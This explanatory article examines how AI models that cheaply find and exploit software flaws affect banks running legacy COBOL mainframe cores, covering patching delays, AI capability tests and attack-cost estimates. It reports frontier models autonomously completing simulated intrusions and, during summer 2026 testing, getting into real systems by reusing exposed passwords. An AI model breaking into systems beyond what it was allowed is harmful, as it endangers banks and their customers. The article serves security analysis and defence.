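# Legacy core banking software when AI makes software flaws cheap to find

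## Core banking software and the life of a flaw

A core banking system is the software that holds a bank's accounts and posts deposits, loans and payments to them. Many banks still run one that programmers wrote decades ago, often in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. It usually runs on a mainframe, a large central computer for high-volume transactions. *Core Banking Systems and Options for Modernization* (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024) reports that some legacy cores at US banks and credit unions are up to 40 years old. These systems are dependable, but changing them is slow and risky.

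That slowness became a pressing security question in 2026. On 7 April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, which are working methods or programs that use a flaw. Anthropic at first gave it only to selected organisations, for defence, under a programme named Project Glasswing. *AI-boosted hacks with Anthropic’s Mythos could have dire consequences for banks*, a Reuters story in BusinessWorld, reports that officials in the United States, Canada and Britain met senior bankers about the model. Security specialists in the story worried about banks' mixture of new tools with decades-old software, and about the few suppliers that many banks share. In May a spokesperson for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, told S&P Global (2026) that existing ways of disclosing flaws and deploying patches could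 become "structurally inadequate". Whether that holds for a bank's core depends on what the core consists of, who can repair each part, and how long a repair takes.

### From the phone to the ledger

Suppose a customer uses her bank's phone app to send $50 to a friend at another bank. The app passes the request over the internet to the bank's web servers, which check her identity. Connecting software, or middleware, then turns the request into a message that the older programs on the mainframe can accept. So far no system has touched her balance, because it is in the core.

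On the mainframe, the message reaches a transaction manager, a program that receives many requests at once and starts the right banking code for each. CICS and IMS are among the most widely used on z/OS, IBM's main operating system for its mainframes, according to IBM's *Transaction management systems on z/OS*. IBM Redbooks, the company's technical manuals, explain that CICS authorises the user, allots memory and passes database requests to a database manager such as IBM's Db2. For the $50 payment, CICS starts a COBOL program that reads the customer's record, compares her balance with the amount, writes the debit, and writes a matching entry for the money now due to the other bank. If a step fails, the system undoes the earlier ones, so the ledger never records only part of the payment.

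Such a transaction usually takes less than a second, according to IBM's *Mainframes working with you*. Customers make more of them than they notice. A test lead at IBM estimates that logging in, checking one balance, moving some money and logging off involves five to ten interactions with the mainframe.

Core banking software does the other half of its work at night, in batches. IBM's *Mainframe workloads* (2010) divides most of what mainframes do into online transactions, with a user at the other end, and batch processing, in which programs work through large files and produce output such as quarterly statements. *Final Notice* (2014), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to the Royal Bank of Scotland group, gives a clear account of a bank's nightly batch. A batch scheduler puts jobs into queues and makes sure they run in the correct order. The jobs cover withdrawals and deposits,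 clearing between banks, payroll, and changes to standing orders and addresses. The day's batch is complete when all balances are final.

Large banks tend to run all this themselves. Most smaller banks rent a packaged core from a core provider, a company that supplies or runs the core banking system for them. The US market is concentrated. In a 2022 survey cited by the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, 42 percent of banks used a Fiserv core, 21 percent one from Jack Henry and 9 percent one from FIS. Of the banks surveyed, 61 percent had been with their provider for more than ten years. The provider often also supplies the connections around the core, including the link to instant payment networks (Alcazar, Baird and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Core Banking Services Providers in Facilitating Instant Payments*).

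Renting a core does not guarantee newer code. The *Request for Information Regarding Community Banks' Engagement With Core Service Providers* (2025) from the OCC, which supervises US national banks, drew on consultations in which small banks complained about their providers' dated programming languages.

### How many banks, how much COBOL

Articles about old banking software nearly always open with a few large numbers, most of which come from companies that sell mainframes or COBOL tools.

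The figures for how many top banks use mainframes come from IBM itself. An IBM press release from the System z10 era said that mainframes powered all of the top 50 banks worldwide. IBM (2022) counted 45 of the top 50, SiliconANGLE (2025) repeated that number on IBM's authority, and IBM now gives 44. IBM's current wording is that these banks "favor" the mainframe, which need not mean that their core accounts are on it. Its claims about the mainframe's share of transactions are even harder to use. In 2022 the figure was 70 percent of global transactions by value, from a study that IBM commissioned, and it is now 87 percent of all transactions. The two figures may well measure different things, so the increase is not evidence of growth.

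Some evidence comes from outside IBM. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Even AI can’t take down the mainframe* is based on interviews with 15 technology professionals at banks in North America, the UK and Europe between December 2025 and February 2026. More than half of core banking applications ran on mainframes, and at some banks more than three quarters did. The sample is small, and because the interviews were about mainframe modernisation, it probably over-represents banks that have mainframes. Still, like IBM's figures, the result indicates that large established banks normally run their core systems on mainframes.

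The estimate of how much COBOL is in use is weaker. The usual figure, 800 billion lines in daily use, comes from Vanson Bourne's *Size of COBOL* (2022), a survey of 1,104 people for Micro Focus, which sells COBOL tools and saw the new number as a chance to "own" the COBOL space. *How much COBOL is really out there?* (Mortimer and Airey, 2024) describes the method. Respondents guessed how much COBOL their organisation had in production, and the researchers adjusted the guesses for uncertainty, then weighted them with Micro Focus's estimates of market size to get a range of 775 to 850 billion lines. Only 40 percent of respondents were very confident of their guess. Only about a quarter worked in finance, banking or insurance, so the total does not measure bank code.

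Older figures are no better. Fortune (2023) gave a range of 220 to 800 billion lines from OpenText, which had by then bought Micro Focus. Cobsolete, a personal blog, traces the once-common 150 to 300 billion to a 1995 forecast of what the year-2000 bug would cost ($300 billion, at a dollar a line) and a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users. The blog is polemical, but the weakness it describes is real, and nobody has counted the world's COBOL. A bank's security depends far more on how well the bank knows and can repair its own programs than on the world total.

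### Three layers of code

A mainframe core contains code from three kinds of author, and a flaw means something different in each.

| Layer | Examples | Who can read the source code | Who must write the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's system software | z/OS, CICS, Db2 | IBM | IBM |
| Other vendors' products | Batch schedulers, monitoring tools, open-source components | The vendor, or anyone if the code is open source | The vendor or the open-source project |
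| The bank's own COBOL | Programs for deposits, loans, interest and payments | The bank's staff and contractors | The bank |

IBM treats flaws in its layer as confidential. IBM (2026) says it does not publish security data for its mainframes and gives the details only to vetted customers, on a portal separate from its public notices. It argues that the mainframe community is small and well known. Every z/OS customer holds a licence, so IBM can reach them all without telling attackers anything. A customer may not even show the material to an outside auditor without IBM's consent. The company concedes that this approach has pros and cons. One drawback is that outsiders cannot judge how many flaws z/OS has had, because a short public record does not show that there were few.

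Products from other vendors, such as the batch scheduler, are easy to forget because they seldom hold any accounts. The Royal Bank of Scotland group used a scheduler named CA-7, according to Computer Weekly's *Regulators fine Royal Bank of Scotland ₤56m for IT failure*, and the scheduler's failure in 2012 stopped millions of customers' accounts from updating.

No outside party will ever issue a patch for the third layer, because the bank's programmers wrote the code for that bank alone. If a program that calculates interest or releases payments has a flaw, the bank must find the flaw, fix it and test the fix itself. Secrecy gives some protection, since an outsider cannot read the code without first stealing it, but it also means that the researchers who examine widely used software never look at this code.

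With a packaged core, the provider takes over the bank's role in the third layer. The Kansas City Fed notes that some contracts give the provider sole ownership of the source code and every modification, so a bank may have no right to repair even features it paid for. IBM's *Banking on mainframe-led digital transformation for financial services* describes Atruvia, a technology company that serves more than 800 banks from eight mainframes. A flaw in Atruvia's systems could expose all of those banks until it is repaired, and a single repair could protect them all.

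### Why banks change the core slowly

Probably no one at a bank with an old core fully understands how its parts depend on each other. Alcazar and colleagues describe legacy cores as monolithic, with parts that have become intertwined, often confusingly, after years of patches and custom work. Mergers make this worse. Antony Jenkins, a former head of Barclays who now sells replacement systems to banks, told Reuters that old systems of different generations are "layered and often heavily intertwined", in a story Firstpost published as *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017). The original programmers rarely wrote handbooks, according to the same story.

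Many of those programmers have since retired or died. The 2017 story centred on a firm of some 20 COBOL consultants, many of them at retirement age, that banks called when something broke. IBM answered that it had trained more than 180,000 developers in 12 years. Training only partly solves the problem, because a newcomer who knows COBOL still has to learn the particular bank's code. IBM writes in its later marketing that many banks are afraid to touch their old mainframe code and that the engineers who designed it are often gone.

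The core also has no idle period, because customers expect online service around the clock and the batch run fills the night. Banks therefore test changes at length and put them through approval boards before installing them in planned windows. Deloitte, a consultancy that advises banks on this work, notes that changing one legacy component can affect others, so banks must test all the connected systems. It adds that banks designed their approval chains for control rather than speed.

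The FCA's *Implementing Technology Change* (2021) reviewed more than a million changes that 23 UK financial firms made in 2019. Most of the firms changed their core systems between once a month and once a quarter. Over 90 percent relied on legacy technology in some form, and those with less of it had fewer failed changes. This is only a correlation, and the sample is small and includes insurers, but it fits the engineers' complaints. About 1.6 percent of all changes caused an incident, compared with 3.8 percent of major ones. The approval boards seem to have stopped few changes. They approved over 90 percent of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year.

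In the review, emergency changes, which include urgent security patches, caused a new incident in only 1.5 percent of cases. This result runs against the idea that haste is what breaks systems. The FCA suggests that staff may have logged problems under an incident already open, which would make the figure too low, or that firms may take special care in an emergency.

The failure of June 2012, which the FCA reconstructed day by day, clearly shows what a bank fears. On Sunday 17 June the Royal Bank of Scotland group upgraded the batch scheduler for NatWest and Ulster Bank because the old version was losing support. Monday night's run went badly, and staff had to re-enter failed jobs by hand. On Tuesday they removed the upgrade. They had tested going back from Version 2 to Version 1, but they had installed Version 2A, which contained an extra patch and was incompatible with Version 1. Jobs vanished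 from the queues. By Thursday Ulster Bank was more than a day behind, and successive days' batches had begun to interfere with each other.

The failure, which involved no attacker, affected at least 6.5 million UK customers, and Ulster Bank's systems did not fully recover until 10 July. The FCA fined the banks £42 million, and they paid about £70 million in redress to UK customers. A bank that remembers such cases and delays a security patch is weighing a familiar kind of failure against an attack that may never come. Delaying was defensible while working exploits were slow and expensive to make.

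### From written flaw to installed patch

A flaw begins when a programmer writes a mistake into the code, and it can stay there unnoticed for years. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common open-source program for video and audio, according to a Reuters story in BusinessWorld. Eventually the maker, an outside researcher, an attacker, or now an AI model finds the flaw. While neither the maker nor the public knows of it, the flaw is a zero-day. A well-meaning finder tells the maker in private, the maker writes a patch, and the two publish the flaw and the patch together. Each customer then has to install the patch. Someone may build an exploit at any point after the discovery.

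When a flaw is disclosed, it usually receives a CVE number so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The number consists of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, approved organisations assign the numbers, and many of these are the suppliers of the affected products. A flaw qualifies only if someone has disclosed it publicly or is expected to, according to the condition quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program’s new rules*. MITRE, the non-profit that assigns numbers where no other body will, does not publish records for undisclosed flaws. A flaw in a bank's private COBOL will therefore normally never have a CVE number, so scanning tools that look for known CVEs will miss it and public statistics built on CVE records will leave it out.

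The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The base score reflects whether an attacker needs access to the machine or can work over a network, how hard the attack is, and how much it damages the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. The customer can add an environmental score for its own circumstances. IBM, which gives CVSS data to its vetted mainframe customers, uses examples to show that the base score alone can mislead. One flaw scores 7.2 because it does complete damage, but only an attacker already on the system can use it. Another does partial damage and scores 5.8, but an attacker can use it across a network, and it may be the more urgent of the two for some banks.

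The danger from a flaw with a known patch depends on a race between the bank and the attacker. The exposure window is the time during which an exploit exists and the patch is not yet installed:

exposure window = max(0, time to install the patch − time to a working exploit)

Both times are measured from the day of disclosure. Suppose a maker discloses a flaw and releases its patch on the same day, a working exploit appears on day 5, and the bank installs the patch on day 30. The window is 25 days. If the bank had installed the patch on day 3, the subtraction would give minus 2, which counts as a window of zero. An exploit that exists before disclosure has a negative time. If the exploit appeared ten days before disclosure and the bank patched on day 30, the window would be 40 days, and patching immediately on disclosure would have removed only the last 30.

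The window can grow even if the bank changes nothing. A bank that always installs patches on day 30 has no window if exploits take 30 days to build, but a 29-day window if they take one day. The time before installation consists of the wait for the maker to release a patch and then patch latency, the time from release to installation. A bank that changes its core only in quarterly releases will hold a patch for about 45 days on average, and for up to 90. With monthly releases, the average is about 15 days. Emergency changes let a bank install a patch without waiting for the next scheduled release.

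The formula covers one flaw on one system, and it measures the opportunity for attack rather than the loss, since an attacker still has to reach the vulnerable program. It fits the bank's own COBOL least well, because the count there can start only on the day the bank learns of the flaw. If an attacker finds the flaw first and keeps it secret, the window stays open until the bank's own staff find it too.

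## The case that attackers gain

A bank is exposed for longer when working exploits arrive sooner and it installs patches no faster. People who expect AI to favour attackers start from this point and argue that frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given date) have made flaws cheap to find and exploit. In their view, a bank has to protect every way in while an attacker needs only one, and institutions with slow procedures and old custom code will fall behind first. Flaws that look harmless individually can do serious damage when combined. Banks also share suppliers and lend to one another, so a break-in at one could harm many. There is now strong evidence that exploits have become cheap, but little evidence on contagion between banks.

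### What the spring tests measured

Since 2023, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can attack computers. Its basic exercise is the capture-the-flag task, in which a model must find and exploit a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden token. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, describes a suite of 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty. Before April 2025, no model could complete any task in the expert tier. Claude Mythos Preview later had a pass rate of 68.6 percent on that tier, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a few weeks after it, reached 71.4 percent.

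AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* instead reports 73 percent for Mythos Preview. Neither publication explains the difference, which is larger than the gap between the two models, so it is safest to treat the models as about equally good.

A model that solves puzzles may still be unable to complete a whole intrusion. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text and code that a model reads and writes). Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports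 that a later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six attempts and GPT-5.5 in three.

The test networks were easy targets. AISI placed the model inside the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access. A large bank has far more machines and a security team on duty.

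Turning a known flaw into an exploit is a separate skill, and it is directly relevant to the exposure window. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured this skill on 898 real flaws in ordinary C and C++ programs, the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to make the target run unauthorized code. Mythos Preview succeeded with 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 with 120.

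For those runs the researchers switched off standard protections, such as the random placement of programs in memory. When they repeated the successful tasks with the protections on, the totals fell to 45 and 21, or about 5 and 2 percent of all the flaws. Two other results suggest that the main figures understate what the models could do. When the researchers allowed Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits after the first two. The main figures also exclude break-ins through a different flaw from the one the model had been given, which happened often, 69 times with Mythos Preview and 90 times with GPT-5.5.

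A GPT-5.5 run cost only $34.55 on average, including failures, or about $260 for each working exploit. Counting only the 21 exploits that worked despite the protections, the cost was nearly $1,500 each, excluding repeat runs. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a 2017 finding that specialists took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into an exploit. An ordinary customer could not have bought the same result, because OpenAI's default safety filters stopped GPT-5.5 from making any progress on these tasks. The benchmark contains no z/OS software or COBOL, so its results apply better to the software around a mainframe core than to the core itself.

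### The models of autumn 2026

The spring results are already out of date. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded that trend. AISI then built harder simulations with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. The hardest is Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route for the attacker to find.

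AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run of the test, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and no human help, and that the speed of progress had surprised AISI. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result shows what an attacker could do with an unrestricted model of this quality, but not what a member of the public can do with the released product.

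Tests on real products give more mixed results. Irregular, a company that measures the hacking ability of AI models, worked with OpenAI to test GPT-6 Astra on 226 challenges using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, it found several zero-days, including one in a widely used open-source database that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. But most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the top tier. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

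OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) is more alarming. It rates GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level none of the company's earlier models reached. The rating means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Irregular and OpenAI may simply define "well-protected" differently. Either way, a bank should assume that ordinary networked software, including the web servers and middleware in front of its core, now contains flaws that an AI model can find and use for a modest sum.

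Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that models improve so fast at this work because it gives quicker and clearer feedback than most other kinds of work. An attack is a sequence of steps, and after each one the target returns an error message, a log entry or some data that shows immediately whether the step worked.

### What an attack costs

The most quoted price for an AI attack also comes from Aldasoro and colleagues. They put a full attack chain with Mythos Preview at $5,000 to $10,000. The calculation is simple:

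cost = number of tokens × price per token

This estimate of the cost of attacking a bank assumes about 100 million tokens, which is also AISI's limit for one attempt at The Last Ones. That many tokens would cost $5,000 to $10,000, at $50 to $100 per million depending on how much the model reads and how much it writes. Nobody measured the cost of a real attack, and the estimate leaves out failed attempts. The earlier version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, so each success would have cost about $17,000 to $33,000 at these prices. The later version finished it in six of ten, which would lower the cost to about $8,000 to $17,000.

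The estimate may also be too high. Aldasoro and colleagues say that models such as Claude Opus 4.8 would cost about a fifth as much as Mythos Preview, which implies $1,000 to $2,000. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the price of a 100-million-token run on the earlier Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at roughly $85. Much of that gap probably comes from discounts on text that a model reads repeatedly.

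Aldasoro and colleagues put the price of an attack using cheaper models, such as Grok or DeepSeek, at $50 to $100. That figure covers the tokens and does not show that the attack would succeed. AISI ran two cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on The Last Ones. GLM-5.2, at an estimated $46 a run, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost an estimated $1.19 a run and did worse. In mid-2026, attempts at those prices failed, at least against a network of this kind.

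That may not last. AISI found that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It warns that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If they do, attackers will be able to run models with that ability on their own machines, where no company can monitor them or cut them off.

AI may change the number of attacks a criminal group can run more than the price of each one. At the BIS prices, a run with Mythos Preview is not clearly cheaper than 20 hours of a human expert's time. But experts are hard to find and can attack only one network at a time, while a criminal group can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for.

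### One way in

Aldasoro and colleagues argue that cheap attack tools favour offence even if both sides adopt AI at the same pace. A defender has to guard all of its systems all the time, while an attacker needs only one weak point, so a tool that makes weak points cheaper to find helps the attacker more.

The argument is older than these models. Its best-known formal version is a 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. As Murphy and Stone summarise it, the analysis found that extra investment by both sides helps attackers while investment is low and defenders once it is high. When both sides search little, the attacker will probably find something the defender has missed. But a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can find nearly all of them.

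A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a system has 20 flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the bank finds and fixes each one in time with probability *d*. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that the attacker can expect to use is:

usable flaws = 20 × a × (1 − d)

If a system has 20 flaws and the attacker and the bank each independently catch 10 percent of them, the attacker has 1.8 usable flaws on average. If AI raises both rates to 50 percent, the average rises to 5. It falls back to 1.8 at 90 percent and to 0.2 at 99 percent. Equal progress therefore helps the attacker until both sides catch half the flaws, and helps the bank after that. A bank whose repairs lag is much worse off: if the attacker finds 90 percent of the flaws and the bank fixes only 30 percent in time, the attacker has 12.6 usable flaws on average.

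Murphy and Stone point out that new features and even security fixes bring new flaws, so real systems do not have the fixed supply of flaws that the model assumes. An old core that changes little comes closer to that assumption than most software does, which should help a bank that can repair what it finds. Attackers' and defenders' searches may also not be independent. If both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the advantage will go to whoever looks first.

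Defenders also have less freedom in how they use AI. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has warned of this. An attacker loses little if an AI agent crashes a stranger's server, but a bank that let an agent change its core banking software unsupervised would risk another failure like the Royal Bank of Scotland's in 2012.

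Asymmetry gives attackers an advantage during the transition, mainly over defenders who fix flaws slowly, but that advantage need not be permanent.

### Old code and late patches

Murphy and Stone focus on "trailing-edge organizations", firms that rely on legacy software, staff their security teams thinly and install patches late. They argue that most such firms have escaped serious attack because there were more vulnerable companies than skilled attackers, who chose the targets most likely to pay. Once AI does the skilled work, a target that used to be too obscure or too much trouble becomes worth trying.

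The paper's second argument is that a patch reveals the flaw it fixes, because anyone can compare the program before and after and see which code changed. Writing an exploit from that information used to take so much skill that many attacks began only after a researcher had published a working example. One of the paper's two authors wrote such exploits for several serious flaws within hours, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the published CVE descriptions and the projects' records of code changes. That model was far weaker than those of 2026. A bank with quarterly releases is now badly placed to install a patch before attackers can exploit the flaw.

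Patches can also lead attackers to flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Murphy and Stone describe how Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing software, in 2025. Within days, hackers working for the Chinese state were exploiting a similar flaw that the patch had not covered. Programmers tend to repeat their mistakes, so code with one flaw often contains others like it. This problem is likely to be worse in large, old programs that seldom change.

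The main case study for this view is the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax, although it happened long before today's AI models. In March that year, the makers of Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building web applications, announced a serious flaw. Equifax began patching promptly but missed an application in an old part of its systems. Chinese state hackers began their attack on 13 May, about two months after the announcement, and took records on some 148 million Americans. Equifax had a security chief, regular audits and a list of known weaknesses in its patching, but it had no reliable record of which software it was running. Many banks with old systems have the same problem. An attacker with AI would probably find an unpatched application in less than two months.

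A bank that rents its core software faces an additional delay because it must wait for its provider to release a fix. After researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library, companies that ran OpenSSL directly could update quickly. Customers whose products had OpenSSL built in had to wait weeks for each supplier to update, test and release its own version, and some suppliers had gone out of business.

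These arguments only partly fit a bank's core. Large banks have old code and change it slowly, as trailing-edge organizations do, but they spend heavily on security and know that criminals want their money. The argument from patches also works only if attackers can see the patch. It applies fully to open-source components and widely sold products, including those in front of the mainframe. It is weaker for z/OS, because IBM gives the details of flaws only to vetted customers. A bank's own COBOL has no public patches to study.

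Custom code has a different weakness, which is that it is now safe only as long as the bank keeps it secret. Murphy and Stone note that state-backed hackers have already broken into private stores of source code. Someone who stole a bank's COBOL ten years ago would have needed a rare specialist to make sense of it, but an AI model can now do much of that reading.

### Small flaws in combination

Banks rank flaws by severity because they cannot fix everything at once, but the ranking can mislead when an attacker uses several flaws together. IBM gives two examples of CVSS scores, one for a flaw that scored 5.8 and one for a flaw that scored 7.2. Only an attacker already on the system can use the second flaw. If the first lets an outsider in over the network, that attacker can then use the second, and the pair is as dangerous as a single flaw with a much higher score. A bank that reserves emergency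 changes for critical flaws, meaning those that score 9 or more, would not make an emergency change for either.

Human attackers have always combined flaws, but doing so takes patience and a wide knowledge of unrelated programs. Murphy and Stone expect AI to be good at it because a model can follow assumptions across many components. They describe a timing fault that is harmless unless it is combined with careless error handling in a second library and a particular use of memory in a third. A different team wrote and tested each part, so no one was responsible for checking the combination. A core banking system that has grown through decades of patches and mergers has many places where separately written parts interact.

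That example is hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues documented a similar case. GPT-5.4, an older model than GPT-5.5, started with a fault in Chrome's JavaScript engine that crashed only a version built for developers. In the released version, the same input produced a harmless error message. The model found the underlying mistake, used it to read memory that should have been out of reach, and extended the attack until it could run a command of its own. The attack failed when the researchers turned the browser's normal protections back on. Even so, a severity score based on the harmless error would have been far too low.

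Zero Energy is better evidence about whole networks than The Last Ones, where the designers had laid out a chain for the model to follow. In Zero Energy, the GPT-6 models had to find the weaknesses themselves and work out which ones could get them further into the network. They did so in every completed run, so a bank would be unwise to assume that a minor flaw will stay minor.

### From one bank to many

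Supervisors worry more about an attack that spreads than about one that harms only a single bank's customers and shareholders. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that when many institutions use the same code or supplier, finding a flaw benefits all of them, but the firm that pays for the search gets only part of the benefit. Each firm may therefore search too little.

*Cyber-Financial Contagion* (Leytes, 2026) tries to estimate how an attack could spread by simulating 60 suppliers of AI services, 220 banks, the service contracts between them and 1,400 loans between banks. An attacker compromises one supplier, and the infection can pass to other suppliers. Banks that depend on an infected supplier become impaired. Badly impaired banks pass losses to the banks that lent to them, and some of those lenders default. Suppliers recover as they deploy patches.

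An attack that started at one of the most critical suppliers impaired an average of 128 banks at the peak and cost the system about $1.6 trillion. One that started at ten unimportant suppliers at once impaired about 27 banks, and the loss was close to zero. In this model, the number of compromised suppliers matters less than how many banks depend on each.

Leytes also argues that harm is convex in patch latency, meaning that each extra day of delay does more damage than the day before. Total harm can still grow proportionally less than latency. In the paper's scenarios, doubling patch latency raised the average loss by 45 percent, from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion, and the number of impaired banks by 19 percent. Faster patching helps in the model, but these results give a bank or supervisor no reason to expect that halving the delay would more than halve the loss.

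The results depend heavily on how infection passes between suppliers. The paper measures this with the basic reproduction number from epidemiology, the average number of others that one infected supplier infects at the start:

R₀ = α × k / γ

Here α is the chance of infecting a given neighbour in one time step (0.10), k is the average number of neighbours (about 41) and γ is the chance of recovering in one step (0.18). The result is about 22.8, and an infection spreads at any value above 1. The result is so high because the model treats two suppliers as neighbours if they share even one bank. Leytes acknowledges that real attackers move through shared code and shared login systems, which would create far fewer links.

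The data are synthetic, and Leytes warns against reading any figure as a forecast for a real institution. The paper also models suppliers of AI services, not core providers. Its largest supplier serves 194 of the 220 banks, or 88 percent, while Fiserv, the largest US core provider, served 42 percent of the banks in the survey that the Kansas City Fed cites. The simulation helps show why concentration matters, but it is much less useful for estimating the loss from an attack on a core provider. A company like Atruvia is a simpler example, because one successful attack on it could reach more than 800 banks without having to spread from one bank to another.

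### What attackers have done so far

For most of 2026, the public record did not show the rise in attacks that would be expected if AI favoured attackers as much as the tests suggest. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks, but its launch brought no catastrophe. In late September, Martin reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The position was much the same on 3 November, when the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

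Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents in which attackers used AI agents with software designed for authorised security testing. One such tool was reportedly used in a compromise at the European Commission. The attackers often relied on cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones.

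The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. The AI agents gave attackers more speed, scale and persistence at lower cost, but no ability that a typical attacker lacked before. Incidents during AI testing fit this pattern. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems while undergoing security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

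The record therefore supports a narrower claim than the laboratory results do. Attackers are using AI to exploit familiar weaknesses faster and in more places. This is consistent with the forecast in NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would change the efficiency of hostile actors more than their goals. There is still no evidence that attackers are using AI to discover new flaws on a large scale. They may not need to while old weaknesses remain open. Victims may also have failed to notice or report the more skilful attacks.

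### The many steps of an intrusion

An attacker needs only one way in to begin an attack, but changing balances in a bank's core takes many more steps. The intruder must move from the first machine to others, gain higher privileges, find a path to the mainframe, learn how this particular bank's programs work, and make changes that nobody notices and reverses. The bank has the advantage during this part of the attack because it needs to catch only one of these steps.

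Even weak checks can greatly reduce an intruder's chance of success when there are many of them. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, like The Last Ones, and the bank has a 5 percent chance of detecting and stopping the intruder at each step. The intruder's chance of getting through all of them is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 percent. If the bank's chance is 10 percent per step, the intruder's falls to about 3 percent. AISI's simulation did not include this kind of opposition.

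Murphy and Stone are otherwise pessimistic about slow organisations, but they accept much of this reply. They expect defenders eventually to gain a decisive advantage in detecting intruders, because the bank controls its own network and an attacker who must achieve something there cannot stay hidden indefinitely. Irregular's results give this some support. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the average success rate in multi-stage attack scenarios rose from 27 to 59 percent, while the rate on tasks that test evasion rose only from 51 to 52 percent.

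The arithmetic assumes that the checks are independent, and often they are not. An intruder with an administrator's stolen password may look legitimate at every step. The reply is also weaker when attempts are inexpensive, because an attacker with a 19 percent chance at each of many banks will probably get into at least one. Detection is useful only if the bank can act on it before the intruder finishes. GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy in a little over five hours, so a bank that reads its alerts the next morning would be too late to stop an attack of that length.

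## The case that defenders gain

An attacker can use a flaw only until the software's owner fixes it, and the fix is permanent. People who expect AI to favour defenders argue that if AI makes flaws easy to find, owners can find and fix most of them, leaving attackers little to use. Many of them accept that attackers may do better at first. According to a summary on daily.dev, Anthropic said when it announced Claude Mythos Preview that the transition might favour attackers but that defenders would benefit more in the long run. In *Defense at the pace threats now demand*, Anthropic adds that it expects such AI abilities to be widely accessible within months, so defenders have to build their lead now.

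British officials make a similar case. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces a joint post with the NCSC on how defenders can keep an advantage by using AI to harden systems, detect and investigate attacks, and automate the response. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference in June 2026 that the UK government was already using AI models to uncover flaws that would once have taken weeks or months to find, as Witts (2026) reports in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead" Of Threats*.

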